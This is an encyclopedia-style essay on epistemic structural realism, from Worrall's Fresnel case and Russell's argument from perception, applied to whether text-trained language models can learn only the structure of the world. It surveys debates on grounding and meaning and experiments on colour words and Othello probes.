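# Epistemic structural realism applied to text-trained language models

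## What structural realism claims

Epistemic structural realism is the view in the philosophy of science that scientists can find out how unobservable things, such as electrons and fields, relate to one another, but not what those things are in themselves. A language model trained only on text may be in a similar position, because it learns from human descriptions without any contact with what they describe. The question is whether the view fits such a model and, if so, whether the well-known objections to the view also apply.

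The French mathematician Henri Poincaré and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell defended versions of structural realism in the early twentieth century, and the American philosopher Grover Maxwell coined the name in 1968. It has been prominent since 1989, when John Worrall, a philosopher of science in London, proposed it as a way to resolve a stalemate over whether to believe what successful theories imply about the unobservable world.

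### The dispute over scientific realism

Scientific realists believe that our most successful theories are at least approximately true, including the parts about things nobody can observe. Their main argument is the no-miracles argument, which Hilary Putnam gave its best-known form in 1975 when he called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If nothing like an electron existed, it would be an astonishing coincidence that calculations about electrons keep giving correct predictions.

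Worrall, in *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, illustrates the argument's appeal with an example from optics. Augustin Fresnel, a French physicist of the early nineteenth century, held that light consists of waves in the ether, an elastic medium that fills all of space. His colleague Poisson showed that the theory had a seemingly absurd consequence: if a small opaque disc is held in light from a point source, the exact centre of its shadow should be as bright as if the disc were not there. Most of Fresnel's peers took this as a refutation, but Arago did the experiment and found the white spot. A theory that could make such a prediction seems to have been right about something real.

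The pessimistic induction is an argument against this, and Larry Laudan gave its most influential version in 1981. Scientists have abandoned many theories that predicted well, and according to current science, the central terms of those theories refer to nothing. For example, there is no ether, and there is no caloric, the fluid that physicists once identified with heat. On this argument, current theories are not different in kind, so we should expect future scientists to abandon them too, and we should not believe what these theories imply about the unobservable.

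The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) describes two common realist replies. Some realists argue that the abandoned terms did refer after all, so that Fresnel was talking about the electromagnetic field when he wrote of the ether. Others believe only the parts of a theory that its predictions depended on. Worrall thought the reply about reference missed the point, because two theorists can refer to the same thing and still give very different accounts of what it is like, and the problem is that these accounts keep changing.

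Some critics think the whole dispute rests on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging a probability without considering how common the thing was to begin with. Colin Howson made this charge against the no-miracles argument, and Peter Lewis made it against the pessimistic induction. Suppose that one candidate theory in a thousand is approximately true, that every true theory predicts well, and that one false theory in a hundred predicts well by luck. Then about eleven theories in a thousand will predict well, and only one of them will be true. In that case, success is a poor guide to truth, and nobody knows the real proportions. A long list of successful but false theories may likewise show only that false theories used to be very common.

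Worrall answers that the fallacy lies in turning the arguments into calculations about science as a whole. He applies the no-miracles argument to one theory at a time, and only where the theory has predicted a new type of phenomenon. He also follows Poincaré in noting that everyone who accepts an ordinary empirical law reasons in much the same way. Kepler found that the recorded positions of a planet lay on an ellipse, and he did not suppose that the astronomer had by chance looked only when the planet was crossing it. This is a fair reply, though it claims less for the arguments. Worrall says only that the two arguments, modestly stated, strongly motivate structural realism but fall well short of proving it.

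His modest version still leaves a realist with a problem. He concedes that the argument would lose its force if even a minority of strikingly predictive theories were radically false. Fresnel's theory looks like such a case, so either its success was a miracle or some part of it was right.

### From Fresnel's ether to Maxwell's field

Worrall's proposal in 1989 was that Fresnel had the structure of light right and its nature wrong. One of Fresnel's own equations makes the claim concrete. When light in air strikes a sheet of glass, some of it bounces back and some enters the glass at a new angle. For light that vibrates at right angles to the plane in which the rays lie, Fresnel's equation for the reflected part is

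R / I = − sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

Here I is the amplitude of the incoming wave and R is the amplitude of the reflected wave. The angles i and r are those that the incoming ray and the ray inside the glass make with a line perpendicular to the surface. The minus sign means that reflection reverses the direction of the vibration. For light that hits ordinary glass at 45 degrees, r is about 28 degrees and the magnitude of R/I is about 0.30. Brightness is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the glass reflects about 9 per cent of this light.

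Fresnel took I and R to measure how far the particles of the ether swing. Write X for the amplitude of the wave inside the glass. He assumed that the ether on the two sides of the surface moves together, which gives

I + R = X

and that no energy disappears at the surface, which, together with his assumptions about the density of the ether, gives

(I − R) cos i sin r = X sin i cos r

Put I + R in place of X in the last line, collect terms, and the equation for reflected light follows.

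Half a century later James Clerk Maxwell developed a theory on which light is an electromagnetic wave. In that theory I, R and X measure the strength of an oscillating electric field. Neither the electric nor the magnetic field along the surface can jump in value between air and glass. The electric condition gives I + R = X, and the magnetic condition gives the other equation. *The Laws of Reflection, Refraction, and Relative Amplitudes* (Neuenschwander, 2026) derives the laws of reflection and refraction, and the relative strengths of the waves, from conditions of this kind. A physicist can therefore still use Fresnel's formula unaltered to calculate how much light a window reflects, but no longer assumes an elastic solid with density and swinging particles. Worrall wrote of the change that "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content".

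Poincaré had drawn the same conclusion from the same case in 1905. He held that "motion" and "electric current" name images we substitute for real objects hidden from us, and that the true relations between those objects are the only reality we can reach. Worrall hoped to respect both rival arguments in this way. Fresnel's success was no miracle, because the relations he described do hold, but the pessimist is still right that Fresnel's picture of the things so related did not last.

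Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, set out the reasoning as a series of premises. Only the mathematics of a theory and the observational meaning of its terms survive a change of theory. The mathematics encodes the structure of whatever the theory is about. Survival reliably indicates approximate truth, and failure to survive reliably indicates approximate falsity. So we should believe the structural claims and distrust the rest.

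Philosophers have disputed each of these premises. Howson and the philosopher of physics Michael Redhead doubt that the optical case is typical, since equations seldom pass unchanged from one theory to the next. Worrall grants this but requires only that the old equations reappear as a limiting case of the new ones, as Newton's equation of motion does within general relativity. Redhead, though sympathetic to structural realism, replies that the mathematics can change character as the limit is taken. For example, the order in which one multiplies two quantities can matter in quantum mechanics but never does in classical mechanics. Such a change makes the continuity between theories odd and "approximately the same structure" hard to define.

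Stathis Psillos disputes the claim that only structure survives. He points out that equations yield no predictions until someone connects their symbols to things that can be measured. Structural realists accept this and say they always meant to keep a theory's observational meaning along with its equations. Psillos also argues that some of the physics behind Fresnel's derivation, including the conservation of energy and the geometry of the rays at the surface, passed into Maxwell's theory. Votsis counters that these principles are entirely structural. It is difficult to say who is right because Poincaré and Worrall gave equations as examples of structure but did not define it when they made the historical argument.

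The survival of structure also doesn't establish that the structure is true. Stemeroff (2022) notes that, to support realism, its survival must reflect some sense in which both the old and new theories accurately represent the same reality. Otherwise, an opponent can argue that physicists keep the equations for convenience, because they are familiar and they work.

In *Fresnel's Laws, ceteris paribus*, Wright (2017) argues that philosophers have badly distorted this history since the 1980s. Maxwell and his followers continued to believe in an ether rather than replacing it with a free-standing field, and the real break came with Einstein in 1905. The ontology therefore changed later than the usual account says, but Fresnel's laws survived that break too, and Wright accepts that they support structural realism. Wright adds that the laws hold only under particular conditions, which become clear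 when the laws are traced into modern optics, so the laws that survived have a restricted range.

### Structure, relata and isomorphism

Frigg and Votsis set out the mathematical definition of a structure as a set of objects together with one or more relations over those objects. The things that stand in a relation are its relata.

Suppose a cookbook costs £10, a novel £20 and an atlas £30. The cookbook is cheaper than the novel and the atlas, and the novel is cheaper than the atlas, so the relation "cheaper than" holds for three pairs. The relation "born earlier than" also holds for three pairs among a great-grandmother, a grandmother and a mother. If we match the cookbook with the great-grandmother, the novel with the grandmother and the atlas with the mother, one book is cheaper than another exactly when its matched ancestor was born earlier than the other's. A one-to-one matching that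 preserves relations in this way is called an isomorphism, and it shows that the two trios have the same structure. If the novel and the atlas cost the same, "cheaper than" would hold for only two pairs, and no one-to-one matching of books to ancestors would preserve the relation.

Three pieces of paper and three people share a structure if some relation puts each group in a line. Logicians describe such a relation by its extension, the list of objects or pairs for which it holds. This list does not settle what the relation means. In W. V. Quine's standard example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pick out the same animals but differ in meaning. The list does rule out some meanings, such as "creature with a pharynx", since some flatworms have a pharynx and no heart. Knowing the structure of a domain thus narrows down what the relations in it could be without fixing what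 they are.

Fresnel's equation also fits the definition. It picks out a set of number triples, each made up of two angles and a ratio, and the set is the same whether the ratio compares movements of the ether or strengths of an electric field. Structural realists mean this set when they call the equation a structure.

### Three grades of ignorance

The claim that we know structure but not nature leaves open how much we don't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three grades of epistemic structural realism. The three ancestors can illustrate the differences between these grades, if we imagine that the ancestors are as unobservable as electrons.

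On the mildest grade, we can know the ancestors' properties and the relations between them, such as how tall each woman was and who was born before whom. We cannot know the individuals themselves, over and above those properties and relations. This is a small limit on our knowledge, and it fits poorly with the slogan that natures are unknowable, since a person's height is part of what she is like in herself.

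A stricter version also gives up knowledge of intrinsic properties, meaning those a thing has apart from its relations to anything else. We no longer know the women's heights, but we still know that one woman was born earlier than another, and that being born earlier is the relation in question.

Under the strictest grade, we do not know which relation holds among the three things. We know only that some relation puts them in a line, and that if it holds between a first and a second and between the second and a third, it also holds between the first and the third. This description fits both the ancestors and the books, so we could not tell which of them it described.

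Frigg and Votsis warn that the usual slogan, that we know unobservable relations but stay agnostic about unobservable objects, misrepresents the strictest version of structural realism. A realist who believes that mercury is denser than iron claims to know what being denser is. A structuralist of the strictest kind claims to know only formal facts about the relation, such as that nothing is denser than itself, and stays agnostic about what the relation is as well as about the metals.

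Russell held the strictest version, as did Rudolf Carnap at about the same time. In 1912 Russell wrote that physical objects "remain unknown in their intrinsic nature", and by 1927 he recommended "complete agnosticism" about everything in the physical world except its mathematical properties. He based this position on a theory of perception in which we are directly aware only of our own experiences and must infer the structure of their causes, so the intrinsic nature of a table is as hidden from us as that of an electron. Worrall started instead from the history of physics. On his kind of view, we know observable things in full but only the structure of unobservable ones.

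Readers disagree about which grade of structural realism Worrall held, and even about whether his claim concerned what we can know or what exists. In the 1989 paper he quotes Poincaré on the objects that nature hides from us, which suggests that the objects exist and we are ignorant of them. But he also writes that what Newton really discovered were relationships between phenomena, and some readers took him to mean that only relationships exist. He has since said that his claim is about knowledge. In *Miracles and Models* (2007) he describes structural realism as the thesis that we may reasonably believe our successful theories are approximately correct in structure, and may reasonably claim nothing stronger. He has also adopted Ramsey sentences, which replace each theoretical term in a theory with "there is something that...". This brings him close to Russell's grade for unobservable things,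 though the 1989 paper, which gives equations but no definition of structure, does not commit him to it.

### Relations without relata

Worrall can also be read as claiming that relationships are all there is, and some philosophers defend that view. In 1998 James Ladyman distinguished it from the epistemic view and argued for it as the more radical of the two. This position, ontic structural realism, holds that structure is fundamental and that objects are secondary to it or do not exist. Quantum physics provides part of the motivation. Two electrons can be in a joint state in which their spins are certain to be opposite although neither has a definite spin. They may share every other property, including their location. Apparently nothing about either electron then distinguishes it from the other, so it is tempting to treat the relation between them as more basic than the electrons themselves.

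Critics of ontic structural realism describe it as a belief in "relations without relata", usually intending this as a refutation. Anjan Chakravartty argues that one cannot intelligibly believe in relations without also believing that some things are related. Some defenders reply that the relata of any relation turn out, when physicists look more closely, to be further structures, with no bottom level of plain objects. Others agree that relations need relata but deny that the relata must be individuals. Michael Esfeld accepts objects and holds that all their properties are relations to other objects. So "relations without relata" is literally true only of the boldest form of the view, which does away with objects altogether.

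The phrase "relations without relata" does not fit the epistemic view, which holds that the relata exist but that we do not know what they are like. Most defenders of that view go further and take objects and their properties to be more basic than the relations between them. The difference matters for the comparison with language models because the phrase is a tempting description of what a model picks up from text. The epistemic view is the one that suits language models, since we can ask what a model could know of Paris and Lyon from sentences containing their names without denying that the cities exist.

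### How a text-trained model works

A text-trained model is a language model whose training data, inputs and outputs are text alone. Before training, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and gives each token a number. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so shuffling them consistently would not change the model's task.

The model is trained to predict the next token. Given the opening "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains many tens of thousands of tokens. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The program slightly changes the model's adjustable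 numbers, of which a large model has many billions, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Only text corrects the model's predictions about Paris during this process.

Internal vectors are the lists of numbers that a model computes between its input and its prediction. The model first looks up a list, often several thousand numbers long, for each token in the passage. A series of layers then revises each token's list based on the tokens before it, so that the word "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "savings". The final list for the last token in the passage yields the probabilities for the next token. Nobody chooses what the numbers stand for, and they take whatever values help with prediction. Internal vectors still have a structure in the sense defined above, because two lists can lie close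 together or far apart and the directions from one to another can form regular patterns. Researchers can compare this structure with the structure of the things that the text is about.

After this stage, developers usually train the model further on sample answers people have written and on human judgements of the model's own answers. This changes how the model responds to requests, but the training material is still text and people's judgements of text.

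The leading systems of 2026 also accept images and use tools, so they are not text-trained models in this sense. Running a program and reading the result, for instance, gives them a source of correction that no text-only model has. The comparison with epistemic structural realism therefore concerns text-only models and, for the leading systems, the part of their knowledge that text-only training could have supplied.

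## Why a text-trained model might be in the same position

Worrall argued for structural realism from what survives when theories change, and nothing in the training of a single model corresponds to that history. Russell's argument from perception, set out in full in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), is a closer comparison because it starts from someone who has only their own experiences as evidence.

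### Russell's argument from perception

Russell called the basic items of experience percepts. The sound of a piano note is a percept, and it comes at the end of a causal chain that starts with a vibrating string and runs through the air and the ear. Following the reconstruction by Frigg and Votsis, we can state his argument in four premises:

1. We are directly aware only of percepts, so we must infer from them whatever else we know about the physical world.
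2. Different percepts have different causes.
3. Relations among percepts mirror relations among their causes, which means that the two sets of relations have the same logical and mathematical properties.
4. The quality of a percept, such as what a note sounds like, gives us no good reason to believe anything about the quality of its cause.

The conclusion is that we can know the structure of the physical world and have no good reason to think we know more than that. Suppose someone hears three notes, each higher than the last. Premise 2 implies that the notes had three different causes, and premise 3 implies that some relation orders those causes as "higher than" orders the notes. A physicist would add that the relation is "vibrates faster than", but the argument doesn't establish this.

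Stathis Psillos named premise 2 the Helmholtz-Weyl principle, after the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz and the mathematician Hermann Weyl. It is equivalent to the claim that the same cause always produces the same percept. Frigg and Votsis defend the slightly weaker claim that this is true most of the time. They argue that if a tiger looked different every time people met one, nobody would recognise it in time to escape.

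Psillos (2001), in *Is Structural Realism Possible?*, objects that the principle is too weak for Russell's purpose. It rules out two different percepts with the same cause but allows two different causes to produce the same percept. Russell himself noted that a man half a mile away looks the same whether or not he is frowning. So the structure of our percepts may match only part of the structure of the world, and Psillos holds that structural realists need a complete match. They could get one by adding the converse principle, that different causes always produce different percepts, but this would imply that all of the world's structure appears in experience. A realist should leave open the possibility that some of it does not.

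Votsis (2005), in *The Upward Path to Structural Realism*, replies that if the structure of our percepts is isomorphic to part of the world's structure, we know something about that part, even if the rest has no counterpart in our percepts. Russell wrote that differences in the percept imply differences in the object "but not vice-versa". When Votsis presented this reply at a conference, Psillos conceded that his objection fails if a complete match is only the ideal limit of knowledge, but he doubted that Russell saw it that way.

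Votsis's reply succeeds, but it depends almost entirely on premise 3, the mirroring premise. Three different sounds could have three different causes without any relation among the causes that resembles "higher than". Only the mirroring premise lets us infer relations among causes from relations among percepts. It also makes premise 2 redundant, since "different from" is itself a relation. Votsis admits that Russell is unclear about why we should accept the mirroring premise. His own reason is that we could hardly know anything about the external world without it, but this shows only that we need the premise, not that it is true. Whether perception preserves structure is partly an empirical question, and Beni (2016), in *Reconstructing the upward path to structural realism*, defends Russell's version on both experimental and philosophical grounds.

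Elkind and Shipley, in *Why Russell Was Not an Epistemic Structural Realist*, dispute that this was Russell's argument. They argue that he thought we experience relations of space and time directly, and that these same relations also hold among physical things nobody perceives. Russell wrote in 1948 that because the sun looks round we may infer that it is round in physical space, but that we may not infer the same way about its brightness. If Elkind and Shipley are right, Russell's perceiver starts out knowing what a few relations mean.

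### The argument with tokens in place of percepts

For a text-trained model, tokens take the place of percepts and the world that the text describes takes the place of the hidden causes:

1. The model receives only tokens in a certain order, so it must derive from them whatever it encodes about the described world.
2. Different texts have different situations behind them.
3. Relations among tokens mirror relations among the things described.
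4. The tokens themselves give no information about what the described things are like.

If these premises hold, a model can learn the structure of the described world and nothing about its nature.

Premise 1 is true by definition for a text-trained model. Premise 4 is more secure here than in Russell's argument. Someone could suspect that an orange looks the way it does because of what it is like, but the number that stands for "orange" in a model's vocabulary is an arbitrary label.

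Premise 3 needs some interpretation, because the order of tokens within a sentence does not mirror geography. "Paris is north of Lyon" and "Lyon is south of Paris" describe the same fact with the place names in opposite orders. The relations that could mirror geography are patterns across many sentences, such as which place names occur with "north of", and on which side of it. A model is therefore worse off than Russell's perceiver, on Elkind and Shipley's reading, because the only relation it receives directly is token order, which does not in general hold among the things described. Its position is nearer to the strictest grade of structural realism, on which even the relations are unknown except for their formal properties.

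Premise 2 fails as stated because of paraphrase. "The parcel came on Tuesday" and "It was on Tuesday that the parcel arrived" are different texts about one event. We can repair the premise by counting the writer's choice of words as part of the cause. Perception needs a similar allowance, since a table looks different from the two ends of a room and the viewer's position is part of the reason. But a difference between two texts may then reflect only a difference between two writers, so a model has to learn which differences to ignore.

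In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) give an example of a model that had not learned this. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box in all ten trials. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it gave the opposite answer in eight of ten trials. They suggest that the model was judging which phrase was more plausible given the patterns in its training text, and that this works less well for rarer phrases. The example shows that a model can answer correctly without grasping the situation, but it is a single pair of questions put to one model from 2023, so it does not show that text-trained models in general fail in this way.

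Fiction is a problem for premise 3. "Holmes shares rooms with Watson in Baker Street" has the same form as a sentence from a biography, but the relation it describes never held between two real men. Dreams raise the same problem for perception, but a dreamer wakes up. A model instead has the surrounding text, in which the name Holmes often appears near words such as "story" and "Conan Doyle". These clues may be enough for a model to encode fictional people differently from real ones, though the sentence about Baker Street would not be enough on its own.

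Errors matter most when many writers share them. If one book misprints the date of a battle, a hundred others outweigh it. But many books have repeated the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and a model trained only on those books would be penalized less for predicting the mistake than for predicting the truth. Votsis allows some mismatch between percepts and the world so long as perception is reliable overall, and we can make the same allowance for text. The reliability of text will vary by subject, and should be high for the locations of capital cities, which many people have reason to get right, and lower for popular beliefs that few people check.

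Facts that nobody wrote down correspond to the distant man's frown. Caesar may or may not have had a cold on his tenth birthday, and every surviving text would be the same either way. Votsis's reply applies here too, because such facts show only that the world has structure that text does not reflect. A model can also fill some of the gaps by inference. From the facts that Paris is north of Lyon and Lyon is north of Marseille, it could work out that Paris is north of Marseille even if no one had written it. Other gaps are harder to fill because they are systematic. People seldom write down what every reader already knows, such as that a person's elbows move with her when she walks into a kitchen.

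These cases weaken the argument but do not refute it. Text reflects part of the world's structure, with some distortion, and how much it reflects depends on the subject. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given model has learned, for example, the structure of colours or of a map.

### The octopus

Another structuralist argument concerns language. Poincaré held that sensations are private, so we can communicate only the relations between them. One person cannot convey to another what two shades of green look like, but can convey that one is darker. In Quine's version, a man goes into a room we have never seen and then describes what is in it. On this view, whatever words he uses, he conveys only the structure of the room's contents. Frigg and Votsis add that if we had been in the room with him, he could still have conveyed only structure, but we could have connected it with our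 own perceptions.

If this is correct, text conveys only structure to any reader, and human readers supply the rest from their own experience. A model has no such experience, so even "darker" is just a token with a pattern of use. Frigg and Votsis stress that the argument is conditional. It shows that if we have public knowledge of the world, that knowledge is structural, but it doesn't show that we have any.

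The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller drew a more negative conclusion in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two people on separate islands who talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen anything on land taps the cable and learns the patterns of the conversation so well that it can imitate one of the speakers. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus still doesn't understand what the speakers say. If it had to pick out a coconut from among other objects, its skill with the word "coconut" wouldn't help. Knowing how that word relates to other words wouldn't help either, because the octopus has never encountered their referents. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on linguistic form falls short because "it lacks the ability to connect its utterances to the world".

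The coconut example is compatible with structural realism. A structural realist expects the octopus to know how coconuts relate to palm trees and milk without knowing which object is a coconut. Both sides agree that the octopus can't identify a coconut, but they disagree about whether its grasp of the relations should be called meaning or knowledge.

Bender and Koller go further with another example, in which one islander invents a catapult and tells the other about it. They say the octopus will be unable to understand what the catapult is or predict how it works, because it is new to the conversation. If so, the octopus also lacks useful structure. But the inventor has to explain the device in words such as "rope", "bend" and "throw", and the octopus already knows a good deal about how those words are used. It may be able to work out from the description that a heavier stone will not fly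 as far.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare a sufficiently capable octopus to scientists who form hypotheses about microscopic things to explain the patterns they observe. The octopus could form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce the messages on the cable. This puts it in the situation that structural realism was meant to describe. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that language models form such explicit hypotheses, and they have no firm view on whether the octopus can represent the catapult.

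### Meaning as relations among concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption behind the octopus example, that a word gets its meaning from what it refers to. "Justice" has no obvious referent. We understand "aphid-sized accordion" although nobody has ever seen one, and "perpetual motion machine" although there could not be one. We can even infer that the king of San Francisco, who does not exist, would probably live somewhere grand.

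They argue that reference is not central even to our concepts of many ordinary objects. A country could make its postage stamps out of clear glass, or sell stamps that exist only as entries in a computer. We would still recognise these as stamps, because a stamp is something one pays for so that a letter will be delivered. The concept's connections to others, such as payment and delivery, matter most. When credit cards were introduced, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. One of its standard examples comes from physics, where the equation F = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them. Most people who use the equation have only a vague idea of what mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about mass are still meaningful.

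On this view, we can find out whether a model's words have meaning by looking at how its internal states relate to one another. A model that assigns a high probability to stamps being stuck on letters so that the letters can be delivered has acquired part of the role of "stamp". Piantadosi and Hill do not claim that it has the whole concept. They treat reference as one part of a concept's role, more important for some words than others, and accept that models trained on both images and text match human judgements better than models trained on text alone.

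Piantadosi and Hill also give a reason to expect that text preserves these relations, which the mirroring premise requires. People's concepts shape what they write, so a learner can work back from the writing to the concepts, much as astronomers worked out a theory of gravity from the motion of the moon. They compare text to a single measurement of a complicated system. In 1980 the physicist Norman Packard and his colleagues showed that one can sometimes recover the geometry of a system with many variables by recording only one of them over time. For example, we can't tell from a single reading of a pendulum's position whether it is swinging left or right, but we can from two readings a moment apart, so a series of positions also contains information about speed.

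The pendulum comparison shows that a narrow record can contain more than one would expect, but text is much less tidy. A pendulum obeys fixed laws and the observer measures it the same way every time, whereas text comes from millions of people with different purposes. Reasoning back from text also leads first to human concepts, and only through them to stamps and coconuts.

The examples of words without referents establish less than Piantadosi and Hill need. "The king of San Francisco" refers to no one, but we understand it through "king" and "San Francisco", which do refer. It does not follow that a whole vocabulary could have meaning if none of its words were connected to anything outside it. Piantadosi and Hill believe that the right relations among concepts allow one to determine what the words refer to. Newman's reply to Russell, *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928),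 had already raised a serious difficulty for this kind of claim.

### How a model differs from a scientist

No physicist can compare a theory of the electron with the electron's nature, but the things hidden from a text-trained model are mostly familiar to the people who wrote its training text. Anyone with a coconut, for example, can check a model's description of coconuts. The model's ignorance therefore comes from how developers trained it and could end if they gave it a camera. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point against Bender and Koller. They argue that even if text alone cannot connect a model to the world, the same kind of network can process images, so the objection applies to the training data and not to the design.

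The contrast between people and models is less sharp on Russell's version of structural realism, since he thought the intrinsic nature of a coconut is hidden from people too. It disappears for electrons. According to structural realism, the physicists who wrote about electrons knew only their structure, and a model that learns from those physicists is one step further removed.

A model also receives its evidence already sorted into concepts. Before anyone could write "the coconut fell from the tree", people had to treat coconuts as a kind of thing and distinguish a fall from a throw. Scientists also rely on instruments that people designed with concepts in mind, but the readings can still surprise scientists, as the white spot surprised Fresnel's critics. The sorting helps a model greatly because people have already done much of the work of finding useful categories, but distinctions nobody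 has put into words are likely to be missing.

Scientists can also intervene in what they study. Suppose a record shows that storms follow falls in a barometer's reading. The falls might cause the storms, or a drop in air pressure might cause both. A scientist can find out by pushing the needle down by hand and seeing whether a storm follows. During training, a model cannot do anything to the weather, or even ask for a sentence that would settle the matter.

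A text-trained model can't choose which experiments people carry out, but it can learn the results of many of them because people write about their interventions. Laboratory reports describe what happened when someone changed one thing and left the rest alone, and recipes and repair manuals do the same less formally.

### What "know" requires here

When structural realists say that scientists know structure, they mean knowledge in the ordinary sense. On the usual philosophical account, knowing something requires a belief that is true and well founded. A language model may not meet these conditions even when its answers are correct.

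Yildirim and Paul distinguish two kinds of knowledge. A system has instrumental knowledge if it can perform a wide enough range of tasks with answers that are usually relevant and approximately true. Worldly knowledge also requires the system to use a world model, an internal representation that preserves the causal structure of what it represents. For example, people use a world model of how objects respond to forces when they judge that a ball balances more easily on a box than a box does on a ball. Yildirim and Paul accept that language models have instrumental knowledge and ask how much worldly knowledge comes with it. They suggest that a program might translate well between two languages with little or no worldly knowledge.

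They think prediction could lead to worldly knowledge through compression. A model has far too few adjustable numbers to store its training text word for word, so it has to find regularities. One efficient way to summarise many sentences about falling objects is to encode how objects fall. They call this speculative, since there are many ways to compress the same text. They also expect any world model to be only as detailed as the training requires. Predicting which way spilled water will run, for example, doesn't require calculating its exact path. On this view, worldly knowledge comes in degrees, and a model will probably have more of it on some subjects than others.

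Goldstein and Levinstein ask the more basic question of whether a model's internal states represent anything at all. They survey the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that models satisfy each of them. One example is a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the board or the rules. Li's team trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's internal vectors, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered the vectors to indicate a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit it. This is good evidence that the model was using the information and that the researchers were not just reading it into the vectors. Yildirim and Paul caution that Othello has a small board and simple notation, and that the training set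 contained more than a million examples. Ordinary text may not cover the world as thoroughly as those examples covered Othello.

Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that a match in structure is not enough to determine what a state represents, because several different things can have the same structure. They therefore appeal to other conditions too, including causation. For example, cats cause people to write about them, and that writing in turn causes a model to have certain internal states.

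They also appeal to theories on which a state represents whatever evolution, or a similar process, selected it to track. Training adjusts a model's numbers to improve its predictions, and tracking the world may be a good way to predict text. But an example they take from the philosopher Karen Neander suggests otherwise. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, which helped them catch flies. On Neander's account, these states represent small, dark, moving objects rather than flies. By the same reasoning, a model's states might represent patterns in what people write about cats rather than cats themselves. The case of shared errors supports this reading, since training favours what people write over what is true wherever the two differ.

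Goldstein and Levinstein hold that belief requires stable dispositions to act as well as representations, and they found the evidence for such dispositions in language models suggestive but inconclusive. If they are right, it remains open whether a text-trained model knows, in the ordinary sense, that Paris is north of Lyon. Researchers can still test whether the model's internal vectors encode that relation and whether its answers depend on that encoding.

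## What experiments show about relations learned from text

The argument that a model could learn the structure of the world from text depends on the mirroring premise, that relations among words match relations among the things described. Colour is convenient for testing this premise because psychologists have measured how similar different colours look to people, and a text-trained model has never seen a colour.

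### Colour words and colour space

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, examined three text-trained models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They compared the models' internal vectors for 18 common colour words with the positions of the same colours in CIELAB, a colour space whose three axes run from dark to light, green to red and blue to yellow. The distance between two colours in CIELAB corresponds to how different they look to people, so the space describes human perception rather than light itself. The colours' positions came from an earlier experiment in which 51 people named 330 coloured chips.

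A model's vector for "red" has about a thousand numbers and a position in CIELAB has three, so nobody can compare them number by number. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, gets round this by comparing similarities with similarities. Suppose we have only red, orange and blue, and the three pairs have these similarities on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Pair | To the human eye | In model A | In model B |
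|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Red and blue | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Orange and blue | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Model A's numbers differ from the human ones but put the pairs in the same order. In Model B, red and blue are the most similar pair, perhaps because its training text mentions many flags. Abdou and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is the number of comparisons between pairs that come out the same way in both columns, minus the number that come out differently, divided by the total. Model A matches the human order on all three comparisons and scores 1. Model B matches it on two and differs on one, so it scores (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A model whose order was unrelated to the human one would score about 0.

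The method tests for a second-order isomorphism, a match between the similarities among representations and the similarities among the things represented. A representation need not resemble its object. The vector for "red", for example, need only be closer to the vector for "orange" than to the vector for "blue".

Abdou and colleagues placed the colour words in simple sentences about skirts, fans and other objects that come in many colours. The best layer of BERT scored 0.24, and the best layer of ELECTRA 0.23. A score of 0.24 means that about 62 per cent of the comparisons agreed with human perception, against 50 per cent by chance. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours' positions. So the models had learned a little about how colours relate.

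Much simpler methods also captured some of it. FastText, an older technique that gives each word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23, and one of three methods that only count which words occur close together reached 0.17. The words that occur near colour words evidently reflect some of the structure of colour. This supports the mirroring premise, though it also means that a model doesn't need to be sophisticated to learn that structure. The match was weaker for colour words that often occur in set phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", and stronger for those that describe a wide variety of things. Colour words that occur more often in plain statements such as "the banana is yellow" did not match any better.

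The researchers also trained a linear map to predict each chip's position in CIELAB from the models' vectors. The map explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation than it did when they shuffled the chips. This result is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because each chip's vector was an average of the vectors for the words people had used to name it, and the map had usually been trained on the same words. It could have learned where each of the 18 words belongs without using relations among the vectors. The simple word-counting methods scored 70 to 72 points on the same test, which fits this explanation.

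Yildirim and Paul called the correlation of roughly 0.2 underwhelming, since colour space is simple and there is presumably a great deal of text about colour. They expected larger and better-trained models to score higher. The 2021 results already suggested that size helps, since the smallest version of BERT scored 0.08, the second-largest 0.16 and the largest 0.24.

### Connecting words to a new domain with a few examples

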